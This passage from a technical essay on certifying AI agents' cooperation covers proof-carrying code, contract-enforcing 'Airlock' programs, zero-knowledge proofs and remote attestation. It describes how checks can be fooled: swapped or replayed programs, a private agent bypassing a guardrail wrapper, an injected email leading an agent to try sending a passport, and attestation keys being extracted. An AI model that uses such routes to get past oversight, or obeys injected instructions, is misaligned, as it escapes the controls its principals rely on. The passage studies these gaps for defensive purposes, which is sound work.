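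The property has changed too. Memory safety concerns what a program does to one machine, while S concerns how it treats every certified program, including those that nobody has written yet. This sounds much harder to prove, but the formula for the table entry already begins "for every r and every state of the memory". A counterpart's text and certificate are simply part of the memory when the program starts. For CertBot, the program that only runs V and cooperates if V accepts, S becomes a condition on the output:

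> If V accepts the certificate as a proof that S holds for the other program, then the output is C.

The generator can treat this like any other branch. On the branch where V accepts, the program returns C, so the condition holds. On the other branch, V rejects the certificate, so the "if" part is false and the condition also holds. Necula and Lee's method allows conditions on a program's final result, although the packet filters didn't need one.

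DUPOC is harder to certify because the proof uses Löb's theorem. A generator could still write the formula, but a prover built for arithmetic on memory addresses is unlikely to find the proof.

Programs that never finish are another problem. Necula and Lee's safety theorem guarantees that a certified program makes no forbidden access and that, if it stops, its result meets the required condition. An endless loop satisfies both parts. In a program game, somebody could submit a program that loops forever when it meets CertBot. If the generator's conditions covered only programs that stop, V would accept this program's certificate and CertBot would cooperate. The looping program would then be assigned the default move, D, and its owner would earn 4.

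The formula for S must therefore require the program to halt. Banning backward jumps would be too strict, because V has to loop through the certificate. A single proof that V halts would work for every program that uses V. Some later papers in the *PCC Reading List* concern checkable proofs that a program stays within set resource limits, which is a related guarantee.

Finally, a kernel sets the policy and the application has to comply, whereas two agents each need something from the other. Necula and Lee suggest that a producer might propose its own policy, which the kernel would accept after establishing that the policy implies some basic notion of safety. An agent could similarly prove that its claim implies the one its counterpart asks for. That would satisfy the counterpart, but the two would cooperate only if the agent also accepted the counterpart's certificate.

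### Searching against checking

DUPOC looks for its proof by trying one string after another. If the proof is 1,000 characters long and the alphabet has 64 symbols, there are 64¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, or about 10¹⁸⁰⁶. A computer testing a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁷⁹⁴ seconds to try them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. If the counterpart supplies the proof, V only has to check that one string.

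This comparison overstates the advantage of certificates, since a sensible prover doesn't try strings blindly. The packet filters are a more realistic example. Necula and Lee's prover needed 5 to 10 seconds to find proofs that the kernel could check in about 1 to 2 milliseconds, so finding a proof took thousands of times as long as checking it. Those were routine proofs about short programs, and the gap can be far wider. No known method is fast in every case. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n characters is NP-complete, so a method that was always fast would settle the open question of whether P equals NP.

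The author of a program also has an advantage over any search, because the author usually knows why the program works. One person can turn that knowledge into a proof that every counterpart can check. The receiver should still limit the length of the certificates it will read, because a hostile counterpart could otherwise keep it busy with an enormous one. If V enforces the limit, the limit becomes part of S, and everyone who uses S has to accept it.

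### Cooperators that have no proof

Rice's theorem, which rules out a general test of how programs behave, follows from Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. The same reasoning works for S, even among programs that always halt. Take any program M and use it to build another:

```
TrapBot(other, certificate):
    run M for as many steps as certificate has characters
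    if M has stopped: return D
    return CertBot(other, certificate)
```

If M never stops, TrapBot always makes the same move as CertBot, so S holds for TrapBot. If M stops after, say, a million steps, TrapBot defects against any certified program whose certificate has at least a million characters. Such certificates exist because anyone can lengthen a valid proof by repeating lines, so S does not hold for TrapBot. An algorithm that could decide S for every program could therefore be used to tell whether M stops, and Turing showed that no algorithm can do this in general.

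Some programs honour S but have no certificate. If a program always halts but does not honour S, it defects against some certified program, and that program serves as a finite refutation. If every program that honours S also had a proof, an algorithm could alternate between searching for proofs and searching for refutations until it found one. That would be a general test for S, which cannot exist. A stronger proof system would admit more cooperators, but any sound system whose proofs a program can check will leave some out.

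TrapBot is an example when M is a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, M never stops and TrapBot honours S. But a proof of S for TrapBot would yield a proof that M never stops, and Peano arithmetic would then prove its own consistency, which it can't do. V therefore rejects every certificate that TrapBot's owner could offer, and CertBot defects against a program that would have cooperated with it.

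TrapBot is a contrived example. A practical agent is more likely to lack a certificate because its author can't find a proof, as can happen when the program is long or uses a neural network to make decisions. Necula and Lee suggest making memory safety easier to prove by adding checks that run with the program. An author can make S easier to prove in a similar way, by having the program run V first and return C whenever V accepts. The proof can then ignore the rest of the program, which handles only counterparts without certificates. This changes what the program does, so it suits only an owner who is content to cooperate with every certified program.

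### Proofs about auctions

The closest precedent for certifying a strategic property comes from online auctions. Researchers have proposed that an auction house send buyers' software a proof that its rules have a desirable property, such as that buyers do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. The proof is written for Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, so the buyer's software can check it instead of trusting the auction house.

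The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth v to a buyer, and the highest bid from anyone else is h. If v is greater than h, a buyer who bids v wins and gains v − h. Any other winning bid gives the same gain, and a losing bid gives nothing. If v is less than h, the buyer could win only by bidding more than v and would lose h − v. If v equals h, the buyer gains nothing either way. So bidding v is never worse than any other bid.

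Like a proof of S, this argument covers everything the other participants might do, but it is simpler because the other bids are just numbers. The participants in a program game are programs that can inspect one another, which creates the self-reference. The auction proof also has a familiar gap, because it shows only that the published rules reward honest bidding. A dishonest auction house could still invent a bid just below the highest one and make the winner pay more.

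### Machine-checked results about program games

Handwritten proofs about the programs in this field are easy to get wrong. When Duclaux and colleagues formalized the theory of programs with limited proof searches in Lean 4, they refuted one of the examples in the paper by Critch and colleagues. Language-model agents wrote most of the formalization's approximately 159,000 lines over about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements. They didn't have to trust the agents' proofs, because Lean's kernel, a small proof-checking program, verified every one. Proof-carrying code also pairs an untrusted producer with a trusted checker.

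One of their theorems shows that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length. Critch and colleagues had left this as an open problem. Both programs search for proofs in Peano arithmetic with two added symbols for the actions. One symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, but the axioms leave open which is which, so exchanging the symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Exchanging C and D in the code turns each program into the other. Making this exchange in both programs therefore swaps their places and flips both moves, so they must make opposite moves when they meet. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

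Most of the theorems about outcomes concern particular pairs of programs. The theorem that no program can exploit DUPOC is closer to a certificate, because it covers every counterpart. Its proof relies on the soundness of the system that DUPOC searches. Lean can prove that soundness because its logic is stronger than Peano arithmetic. A counterpart that accepts Lean proofs could therefore verify a guarantee that Peano arithmetic can't prove for every limit at once, but it would have to trust the stronger logic.

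Some outcomes remain open because they depend on the length of a proof that a search fails. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent is exactly CUPOD, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. To reciprocate, DUPOC must prove that it will, which means proving within k symbols that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols finds nothing.

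Proofs of this kind don't always fit within the limit of k symbols. For example, a program might search for a proof that it defects against its own copy, cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. The search can't succeed, because the program would then cooperate and the proof system would have proved something false. The program therefore defects. A proof of at most k symbols that the search fails would readily yield a proof that the program defects, and the search would have found that second proof if it were also within the limit.

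Whether DUPOC and CupodTrollBot cooperate with each other is tied to an unsolved problem in logic. If DUPOC finds its proof, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DUPOC defects and CupodTrollBot gets 0. If DUPOC found the proof, the system could prove, in about k symbols, that it contains no contradiction of length up to about k. Nobody knows whether proofs that short exist. In the main library of eight programs, 2 of the 36 possible pairings depend on the same question.

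Supplied certificates avoid part of this difficulty. When CertBot rejects a counterpart, V has rejected one particular string. Anyone can prove this by writing out V's steps, so the length of the proof depends on V's running time, not on the number of strings a search would have to rule out. A third program could therefore prove how CertBot will treat a given counterpart, whether V accepts or rejects. Proving a claim about every string a counterpart might present, such as the claim that CertBot never cooperates with DefectBot, still runs into the problem of proving consistency.

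### What the receiver still has to trust

In Necula and Lee's design, the receiver trusts the checker, the axioms and the formula generator. The checker was only about five pages of C code, and its rules were simple enough that a suspicious programmer could write their own. Formula generators can be much larger, and *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) mentions one with 23,000 lines of C. If the generator contains a mistake, the checker may correctly verify a proof of the wrong formula.

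Appel's alternative removes the generator. The receiver publishes a logical description of the machine, in which each instruction relates the current state to the next state. A forbidden instruction has no next state, so a program is safe if every state it can reach has one, wherever in memory the program starts. The producer's proof must now include the reasoning about programs that was built into the generator. This makes the proof harder to write, but the receiver no longer has to trust that reasoning.

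Appel, Michael and colleagues built such a system for the Sparc processor and counted the lines of code that a user must trust (*A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, 2003).

| Part of the trusted base | Lines |
|---|---|
| Logic | 135 |
| Arithmetic | 160 |
| How the processor encodes instructions | 460 |
| What the instructions do | 1,005 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| Program that checks proofs and loads code | Under 850 |
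| **Total** | **Under 2,700** |

An earlier proof-carrying system for Java had a trusted base of 36,000 lines, compared with 50,000 to 200,000 for ordinary Java systems. Appel and colleagues cite a finding that early web browsers with Java averaged one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, a 36,000-line base would contain 12 such bugs and a 2,700-line base about one. Line counts are a crude measure, as they acknowledge, but a person can realistically read 2,700 lines.

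More than two-thirds of those lines define what the theorem means. Producers may add their own definitions for use inside a proof, because the checker verifies them. They must not be able to change any definition that the theorem's meaning depends on, or to add axioms, since one bad axiom can make every statement provable.

A checker for S could reuse the logic and arithmetic, but would need a definition of the agents' programming language in place of the description of the Sparc. Because S refers to V, the trusted definitions would also have to include a formal description of V, which has no equivalent in memory safety. This needn't make CertBot's proof much harder, since the argument works whatever strings V accepts. But someone has to make sure the description matches the V the agents actually run. Duclaux and colleagues report a trusted base of ten definitions, but these rest on a large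 library of formal logic and on Lean's kernel, so a receiver would have to trust those as well.

Agents that exchange proofs can do without a certifier, but they depend heavily on shared software. A kernel's owner who distrusts the published checker can write a stricter one, and at worst the kernel will reject some safe programs. An agent that has declared S can't do this safely, because if its checker rejects a certificate that V accepts, the agent may defect against a program with which it promised to cooperate, making its declaration false. If its checker accepts a certificate that V rejects, the agent may cooperate with a program that isn't bound to cooperate in return. Independent versions of V must therefore agree on every string, and if all agents run the same version, a single bug could make them all vulnerable.

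## When the whole policy cannot be proved or shown

CertBot has a short proof because its program is short. An agent built on a language model chooses its moves using billions of learned parameters, and its owner has no comparable proof of how it will act with every counterpart. A checker can still examine that agent's actions one at a time. Another owner might have a proof but refuse to hand over the program it describes. Cryptography can then establish that a condition holds without revealing the data behind it.

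### A proof for each action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) extends proof-carrying code to agents that nobody can inspect. In the paper's example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three hotel nights and a visa. The agency built its own agent, which may favour hotels that pay commission. The two sides sign a formal contract, and the agency's agent then works inside the Airlock, a program that controls the agent's only access to the outside world. Both sides use remote attestation to verify the Airlock's software before they sign.

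| Part of the contract | Travel example |
|---|---|
| Clauses that must hold at every moment | Commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees; send the passport only to the consulate; book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
| Tools, the only actions open to the agent | Rate a hotel, book a hotel, download email, send the passport, settle |
| A model of each tool, listing what may happen during a call | A booking may fail, or it may commit up to the stated amount |
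| Goal | Confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa |
| Settlement | The Airlock pays the agency 300 euros that it holds in escrow |
| Termination | The Airlock refunds the 300 euros if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

The ratings come from a language model with a fixed prompt, both chosen by the two sides at signing. Each use of a tool then goes through three steps:

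1. The agent sends the call together with a proof.
2. The Airlock works out what the proof has to establish, called the obligation, from the contract, the tool's model and what the agent can see.
3. A small proof checker tests the proof. If the proof is valid, the Airlock performs the call and returns the result. Otherwise it does nothing and sends the agent an error message.

In words, the obligation is:

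> In every situation that fits what the agent can see and satisfies the clauses, the tool's model allows at least one outcome, and every outcome it allows satisfies the clauses.

Requiring "at least one outcome" prevents a call that the model doesn't cover from passing. The model would allow no outcomes for such a call, so "every outcome satisfies the clauses" would be trivially true. The situation can also change while the agent is looking for a proof, because between calls the Airlock runs a control routine that checks the deadline and can end the contract. The proof therefore has to remain valid after a stated number of that routine's steps.

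### One booking accepted and one refused

The agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros, because the hotel pays a commission. The price is well within the budget, but the hotel has no recorded rating. Under the booking tool's model, the booking can succeed, and the contract would then include a hotel without a rating of at least 7. The obligation is therefore false, and a sound checker rejects any proof the agent offers. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same 5 because the Airlock recorded the first answer.

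The agent then tries the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and asks to book it for the first night for 900 euros. The family has no other commitments yet, so there are two cases:

- If the booking fails, nothing changes and the clauses still hold.
- If it succeeds, the total is at most 900 euros, which is below 2,000, the rating of 8 is above 7, and the passport has gone nowhere.

The agent's proof is one line that tells Lean to go through the possible responses and calculate each. The checker accepts it and the Airlock makes the booking. The agent has 1,100 euros left for two nights and can split the money between them as it likes. A fixed set of permissions would have needed a limit for each night, or another rule its author had worked out in advance.

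Later an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unknown address. The agent tries, and the Airlock blocks it because the address isn't the consulate's. The Airlock doesn't detect the trick, just as it didn't detect the commission. The agent also claims its fee before the visa arrives, and the claim fails because the agent can't prove that the goal has been met. Once the consulate grants the visa, the same claim succeeds and the Airlock pays the 300 euros without asking the family again.

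### The guarantees and their assumptions

Ciliberto and colleagues prove two main guarantees. The first is commitment, which means that the clauses hold from when the contract starts until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent sends. The second is completion. A contract ends in at most one of three ways: it never starts because its starting conditions fail, it settles from a state in which the goal holds, or it terminates after the control routine finds a reason to stop. If the contract starts and has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by that deadline.

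These guarantees cover malicious agents too, but they depend on seven assumptions about everything around the agent.

| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets through a false proof about the Belvedere |
| The tools' models include everything that can happen | A booking commits more money than its model allows |
| The control routine starts the contract correctly and keeps to the clauses | It waits too long, and the contract runs past its deadline |
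| The Airlock runs as specified | Someone changes the hotel after the checker has accepted the proof |
| The Airlock's records describe the world | The records show 900 euros, but the hotel charges 950 |
| The clauses are enough to protect the family | The flights and hotels satisfy every clause but are in different cities |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent sends out the passport by another route |

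The first four assumptions are enough for the commitment guarantee about the Airlock's own records. The other three extend the guarantees to the real world and to every agent. For the actions the contract covers, the family no longer has to work out how the agency's agent makes decisions, which removes the burden of recognition. Instead, the family relies on the Airlock, the tools' models and the hotels. Evidence about these can at least be reused for many agents, since none of the assumptions depends on which agent is inside.

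The definitions and checked proofs are available in Lean 4. The proofs show that the guarantees follow from the assumptions, but no Lean proof can show that a hotel will respect its stated price. The travel session is an illustration, and Ciliberto and colleagues leave practical evaluation to later work. An agent might not find its proofs in time, even when they exist. A hotel could write its description to get a higher rating from the rating model. If the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, that company sees whatever the agent sends it. Like Szentes, Ciliberto and colleagues warn that binding agreements can harm outsiders.

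### Permitted actions and promised ones

Ciliberto and colleagues develop the method for one agent under one contract. It certifies that each action respects the contract, which is different from a standing promise to cooperate with anyone who makes the same promise. In the example of the two programmers who each decide whether to open a folder to the other, an Airlock can enforce the clause "open the folder only to programs whose certificate V accepts". This gives the owner CertBot's protection against exploitation, but it doesn't make the agent open the folder for anybody, because an agent that does nothing also complies with such a clause.

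It would help to add a deadline to the clause, such as requiring the folder to be open within an hour of V accepting a certificate. The language model might still do nothing, so the control routine would have to open the folder itself. The standard contract also lets the control routine escape a clause by terminating the contract, and the owner would have to rule this out. The language model would then decide only matters the promise doesn't cover. The promise itself would depend on a short, fixed routine that does CertBot's job, and someone could prove the claim S about that routine whatever the language model does.

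### Turning a condition into a polynomial

Suppose the owner has a policy but won't show it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A succinct proof is much shorter than the data or computation it concerns, and much faster to check. Many proof systems offer both properties and work with polynomials, which are expressions such as x² − 4x + 4. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) translates logical conditions into polynomials, where zero means true and any positive value means false.

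| Logic | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| s = t | (s − t)² |
| P and Q | P + Q |
| P or Q | P × Q |
| P holds for every column of a table | The sum of P over the columns |

Take CertBot's rule that it cooperates exactly when V accepts. Let a be 1 if V accepts the counterpart's certificate and 0 if not, and let m be 1 if the program returns C and 0 if it returns D. The rule is "(a = 0 or m = 1) and (a = 1 or m = 0)", which becomes:

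> a²(m − 1)² + (a − 1)²m²

| V's verdict | Move | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts | D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rejects | C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejects | D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is zero in the two cases that follow the rule. The squares keep every term nonnegative, so errors in different places can't cancel out.

The same method works for a record of many encounters. Suppose V accepts in the first and third of three encounters, and the program cooperates only in the first. The verdicts are 1, 0, 1 and the moves are 1, 0, 0. The three totals are 0, 0 and 1, which add up to 1, so the record breaks the rule.

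A table can also record the steps of a calculation. Gabbay's example is raising a number to a power. One column records that 2² = 4 and points to another recording that 2¹ = 2, which points to one recording that 2⁰ = 1. If the column for 2¹ is missing, the condition fails even though 2² is 4, because the table has to contain the steps that support the answer. In principle, an owner could encode V's work on a certificate in the same way, so that a counterpart wouldn't have to take the value of a on trust.

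### Checking a table without seeing it

The next example simplifies how a succinct proof works. Suppose the program did cooperate in the third encounter, so the verdicts and the moves are both 1, 0, 1. The owner wants to show that the program cooperated whenever V accepted, without revealing the table.

1. **Turn the rows into polynomials.** The verdicts become a(x) = (x − 2)², which equals 1, 0 and 1 when x is 1, 2 and 3. The moves are the same, so m(x) = (x − 2)² too.
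2. **Restate the condition.** In each encounter a must be 0 or m must be 1, so a(x) × (m(x) − 1) must be zero at x = 1, 2 and 3. This happens exactly when the expression is a multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). Here the remaining factor is q(x) = x − 2.
3. **Commit.** The owner publishes a short fingerprint of each of a, m and q, and can't change them afterwards.
4. **Test a random point.** The counterpart picks a number, say 10. The owner reveals a(10) = 64, m(10) = 64 and q(10) = 8, with evidence that they match the fingerprints. The counterpart calculates 64 × 63 = 4,032 and 9 × 8 × 7 × 8 = 4,032.

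If the program had defected in the third encounter, no choice of q would make the two sides the same polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most 4 agree at no more than four points. If the counterpart picks at random from 10¹⁸ numbers, a cheat has at most a 4 in 10¹⁸ chance of succeeding. With a million encounters, the chance would still be tiny, and the owner would reveal only three numbers and the evidence for them.

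Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, where a sum of squares can be zero even when the squares are not. Modulo 5, for instance, 1² + 2² = 0. The example avoids this problem by testing half of the rule at a time and leaving out the squares. Gabbay suggests proof systems built for whole numbers as one alternative.

The three revealed numbers still give away a little about the table. To prevent this, the owner adds a random multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) to a and another to m before committing. The values at 1, 2 and 3 stay the same, but the values at any other point become random. The owner can also avoid the back-and-forth by calculating the test point from the fingerprints with a hash function, whose output nobody can predict.

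So far nothing connects the table to real events, so an owner could invent the table. Gabbay's proposed certificate therefore specifies the policy, the action, the public facts about the action, and the approved key and settings for checking the proof. The proof shows that there is some private data that, together with those public facts, satisfies the policy.

Gabbay proves that the translation is correct, meaning that the polynomial is zero exactly when the condition is true. He only outlines the compiler that would turn real policies into efficient polynomials, the connection to a cryptographic system, and how to measure the resources required. The certificate also covers only a single action. "For every" in his translation ranges over the columns of a finite table, so it can cover all recorded encounters but not every counterpart the agent might meet.

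### Hiding a program that has a proof

An owner who has a formal proof of S can, in principle, keep the program secret and still certify the whole policy. V's work on a certificate is an ordinary finite computation. The owner publishes a fingerprint of the program and a zero-knowledge proof of this statement:

> There is a program with this fingerprint, and a certificate for it that V accepts as a proof of S.

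The counterpart learns only that S holds for the hidden program. An owner can therefore keep the program secret and still certify the whole policy, as long as there is a formal proof that it satisfies S. Cryptography can't supply that proof, and an owner without one has to fall back on certifying single actions.

However, the exact-copy program, DUPOC and CIMCIC all need to read their counterpart, so they would defect against a program whose text is hidden.

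Replacing V with a cryptographic checker also changes the meaning of S. There may be false proofs that the checker would accept, although finding one would take an unrealistic amount of computation. CertBot still satisfies S, because the argument for it doesn't depend on which strings the checker accepts, but DUPOC may no longer satisfy it. If some string would pass as a certificate for DefectBot, S requires a program that receives this string to cooperate, and DUPOC would defect. Readmitting DUPOC would require limiting S to certificates that somebody could feasibly produce, which is harder to define.

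### What it costs to prove a network's output

If an agent's decision comes from a neural network, a succinct proof can show that a network with a given fingerprint produced a given output from a given input. Checking the proof takes little computation, but producing it takes a lot. Published figures for the computation required appear in *DiFR* (2025), *zkLLMPoT* (2026) and a survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

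| Proof system | Model and size in parameters | Reported proving cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose compiler | LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 2,646 seconds per token | *DiFR* |
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens | Xia and colleagues |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations it covers in one pass over 512 tokens | *zkLLMPoT* |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 0.27 billion | 1 minute per 86 tokens | Xia and colleagues |
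| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 1 second per 53 tokens | Xia and colleagues |

The systems differ in hardware, security and precision, so the table doesn't rank them. Even measurements of the same system, zkLLM, differ. Xia and colleagues found that proving one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model with it took 47.8 seconds, about 249 times as long as running the layer. At that rate, all 32 layers would take 25.5 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds (about 6.5 minutes) for zkLLM on a model of the same size, with a 183-kilobyte proof that takes 2.36 seconds to check.

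*DiFR* calls zero-knowledge proofs impractical for language models and repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days to prove, plus 23 days to commit to the model. This estimate is too high for current systems. An owner has to commit to a model only once, and newer systems prove a whole answer together instead of starting again for each token. At DeepProve's rate, 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 23 minutes to prove, though its model is tiny by current standards. At Attestable's rate, they would take 38 seconds with a much larger model, but that figure comes from the company's own blog post and has not been peer reviewed.

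Other designs divide the work or give up some secrecy. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a separate proof of a few kilobytes for each layer, so many machines can work at once. The lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run and 12 milliseconds to check it. Its proofs are about 3.4 megabytes and include some of the model's weights, so it doesn't suit an owner who wants to keep all the weights secret.

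### One output and every input

Faster proofs of this kind still wouldn't certify a policy. An owner could commit to a network that cooperates unless the counterpart's message contains a certain phrase, then publish a million valid proofs of cooperative decisions. The next counterpart to use the phrase would still get 0. Xia and colleagues describe a related attack, in which a provider chooses the weights of a large network so that it does only the work of a much smaller one. The proofs remain valid because they show only that the provider ran the committed network, not that the network is good.

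A network that reads messages of limited length has only finitely many inputs, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking its output for each one. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹³⁹⁸ possible messages of 2,000 tokens, far too many to check separately in practice. The owner needs a general argument that covers them all. CertBot's structure provides one in three lines, but a trained network's structure doesn't offer anything so simple.

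Even in a one-off game, proving a single output can leave the player who goes first open to defection. Player 1 can prove that its network read Player 2's program and returned C, which tells Player 2 what Player 1 will do this time. But if that move is final, Player 2 can now defect and collect 4. If Player 1 instead waits for Player 2's proof, Player 2 has the same reason to wait. A proof of S avoids this standoff because both players can publish one before either moves, and each proof guarantees cooperation only with programs that have their own certificates. An escrow could also avoid it by holding both moves until both arrive, as the Airlock does with the agency's fee, but then the players depend on whoever or whatever holds the escrow.

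## Tying a declaration to the program that is running

Suppose an owner publishes CertBot's text with a valid proof that it satisfies S, but actually runs DefectBot, which always defects. The counterpart's checker accepts the proof, so the counterpart cooperates and the owner gets 4. The proof correctly shows that CertBot satisfies S, but it doesn't apply to DefectBot, the program that made the move.

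Program games assume that the program an agent declares is the one it runs. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that research on cooperative AI often makes a similar assumption, that agents can credibly commit to running particular source code. Some learning methods also give each agent access to its opponents' learned parameters, so in practice somebody would have to prove that the opponents really use the parameters they report. Owners who want to keep their parameters private might ask a mediator to confirm the report. But an owner could bribe the mediator to confirm false parameters, and no single agent would have the evidence to expose the fraud.

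Remote attestation gives the mediator's job to hardware.

### How remote attestation works

Many server processors can run a program inside an enclave, a protected area that other software on the machine isn't supposed to read or change. The hardware also holds a secret key for signing reports about what the enclave is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, describe a general architecture for such reports, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. If CertBot's owner wanted to convince a counterpart, the exchange could go like this:

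1. **Measurement.** When the owner loads CertBot, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone changes a single character.
2. **Challenge.** The counterpart sends a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. **Report.** The hardware signs a report containing the measurement and the nonce. CertBot can add data of its own, such as a hash of its move.
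4. **Certificate chain.** The counterpart checks the signature, then checks a certificate in which the hardware's maker vouches for the signing key. To do this, it must already have the maker's public key.
5. **Comparison.** The counterpart works out what CertBot's measurement should be from the published program and compares it with the one in the report.

If the measurements match, the counterpart knows that the machine loaded the program the proof is about.

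The nonce stops the owner from replaying an old report. Suppose the owner runs CertBot on Monday, saves the report, and runs DefectBot on Tuesday. Monday's report has a genuine signature, a genuine certificate chain and the right measurement. It fails only because it doesn't contain Tuesday's nonce.

However, according to a draft standard from the IETF (2026), a new nonce forces the hardware to produce a new signature, but the measurements inside the report may be older. The program's state could also change just after the hardware signs. A signed timestamp would have the same weakness, and Birkholz and colleagues add that many enclaves have no trustworthy clock.

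The nonce also doesn't stop an owner who has two machines. One runs CertBot in a genuine enclave, and the other runs DefectBot and talks to the counterpart. DefectBot forwards the challenge to the enclave, passes back the fresh report, and defects. To prevent this, the enclave can create its own signing key and put the matching public key in the report. The counterpart then accepts only moves signed with that key, which DefectBot doesn't have.

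Makers also use different report formats, so an agent that wants to cooperate with strangers has to handle all of them. This brings back a small part of the recognition problem. Birkholz and colleagues allow for a separate verifier that examines each maker's reports and issues its findings in a common format. An agent then has to deal only with the organisation that runs the verifier, but that organisation joins the trusted base.

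### What a genuine report leaves open

| What the owner does | Does the counterpart find out? |
|---|---|
| Loads DefectBot into the enclave | Yes, because the measurement is wrong |
| Sends an old report | Yes, because the nonce is wrong |
| Forwards a report from another machine | Only if the moves must carry the enclave's signature |
| Loads a program whose settings file tells it to defect | Not if the owner adds the file after the measurement |
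| Replaces the program after sending the report | Only if the counterpart asks for a new report or requires signed moves |
| Blocks the enclave's move | Too late, when no move arrives |
| Acts through a second program outside the enclave | Not from the report |

A proof of S has to cover every state of the machine's memory, so it can't succeed for a program that would follow an instruction in its settings file to defect against a certified counterpart. CertBot doesn't read a settings file. An honest update takes only slightly more work, because the new version has a new measurement and needs its own proof.

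The proof and the report cannot ensure that the owner delivers CertBot's move. Suppose both sides have exchanged genuine reports and both programs return C. If one owner cuts the connection before their program's move is sent, the missing move counts as D by default, and that owner earns 4. Holding each move in escrow until both have arrived would prevent this.

In the folder example, the owner could also run CertBot in the enclave while a second program outside it empties the folder just before CertBot opens it. To prevent this, the enclave would have to control the folder, for instance by holding the only key that decrypts the files.

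### A test with safety guardrails

Nobody seems to have attested a program that honours S, but Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested something similar. A guardrail is a program that checks an AI agent's inputs, actions or answers against a set of rules. Developers can advertise a guardrail and not run it, and people who use the agent online have no way to tell. The proposed system lets a developer prove that a particular open-source guardrail ran, while keeping the agent itself private:

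1. The developer puts the guardrail inside a public wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the agent.
2. The enclave loads the wrapper and measures it.
3. The developer then loads the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover.
4. For each answer, the enclave signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the answer.
5. The user checks the signature, the measurement and the hash.

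Because the report includes a hash of the answer, a developer can't attach it to an answer from some other program.

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as the language model. They ran it in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's cloud version of the technology. To test the checks, they changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100. The checks caught every change. This is good evidence that they implemented the scheme correctly, though they didn't test an attack on the hardware.

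They tried one guardrail that looks for unsafe content and another that checks facts by searching the web.

| Task | Normal time (ms) | Time in the enclave (ms) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check content with Llama Guard 3 | 421 | 547 | 30% |
| Write answers in the content-safety test | 2,050 | 2,828 | 38% |
| Check facts with Loki | 15,964 | 20,408 | 28% |
| Write answers in the factual test | 1,930 | 2,408 | 25% |

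Producing a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. Most of the delay therefore came from the encryption and network connections that the enclave needs. Jin and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for a chatbot. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as a small one that could run the agent without an enclave, mainly because the enclave must keep all its software in memory.

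They warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe content. The guardrail is public, so a malicious developer can practise getting harmful answers past it. The private agent might also find a flaw in the wrapper that lets it run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. To reduce this risk, they suggest letting the developer add only prompts, not executable code.

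Other gaps come from how the demonstration was built. The language model runs on outside servers, so the report can show which service the wrapper calls but not what happens there. A version for the messaging service Telegram leaves the user's message out of the hash, so its reports show that an answer passed through the guardrail but not which question it answered.

A cooperation policy could use the same design, with CertBot in place of the guardrail. The public wrapper alone would choose the move, and the private agent would handle everything else, so persuading the wrapper wouldn't help the agent. Llama Guard has to classify text as safe or unsafe and often makes mistakes, whereas V only has to check each step of a proof.

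The wrapper could still have flaws, and it comes with a lot of other software. Jin and colleagues' measurement covers a Linux kernel, Python and libraries as well as the guardrail. A proof about CertBot's text doesn't cover any of these, so the counterpart has to trust them.

### Researchers forge the reports

Attestation is useful only while the hardware's signing key stays secret. Two related research projects, WireTap (announced 30 September 2025) and TEE.fail (announced 28 October 2025), showed that people with physical access to a server could obtain attestation keys with equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars.

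| Project | Affected products | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
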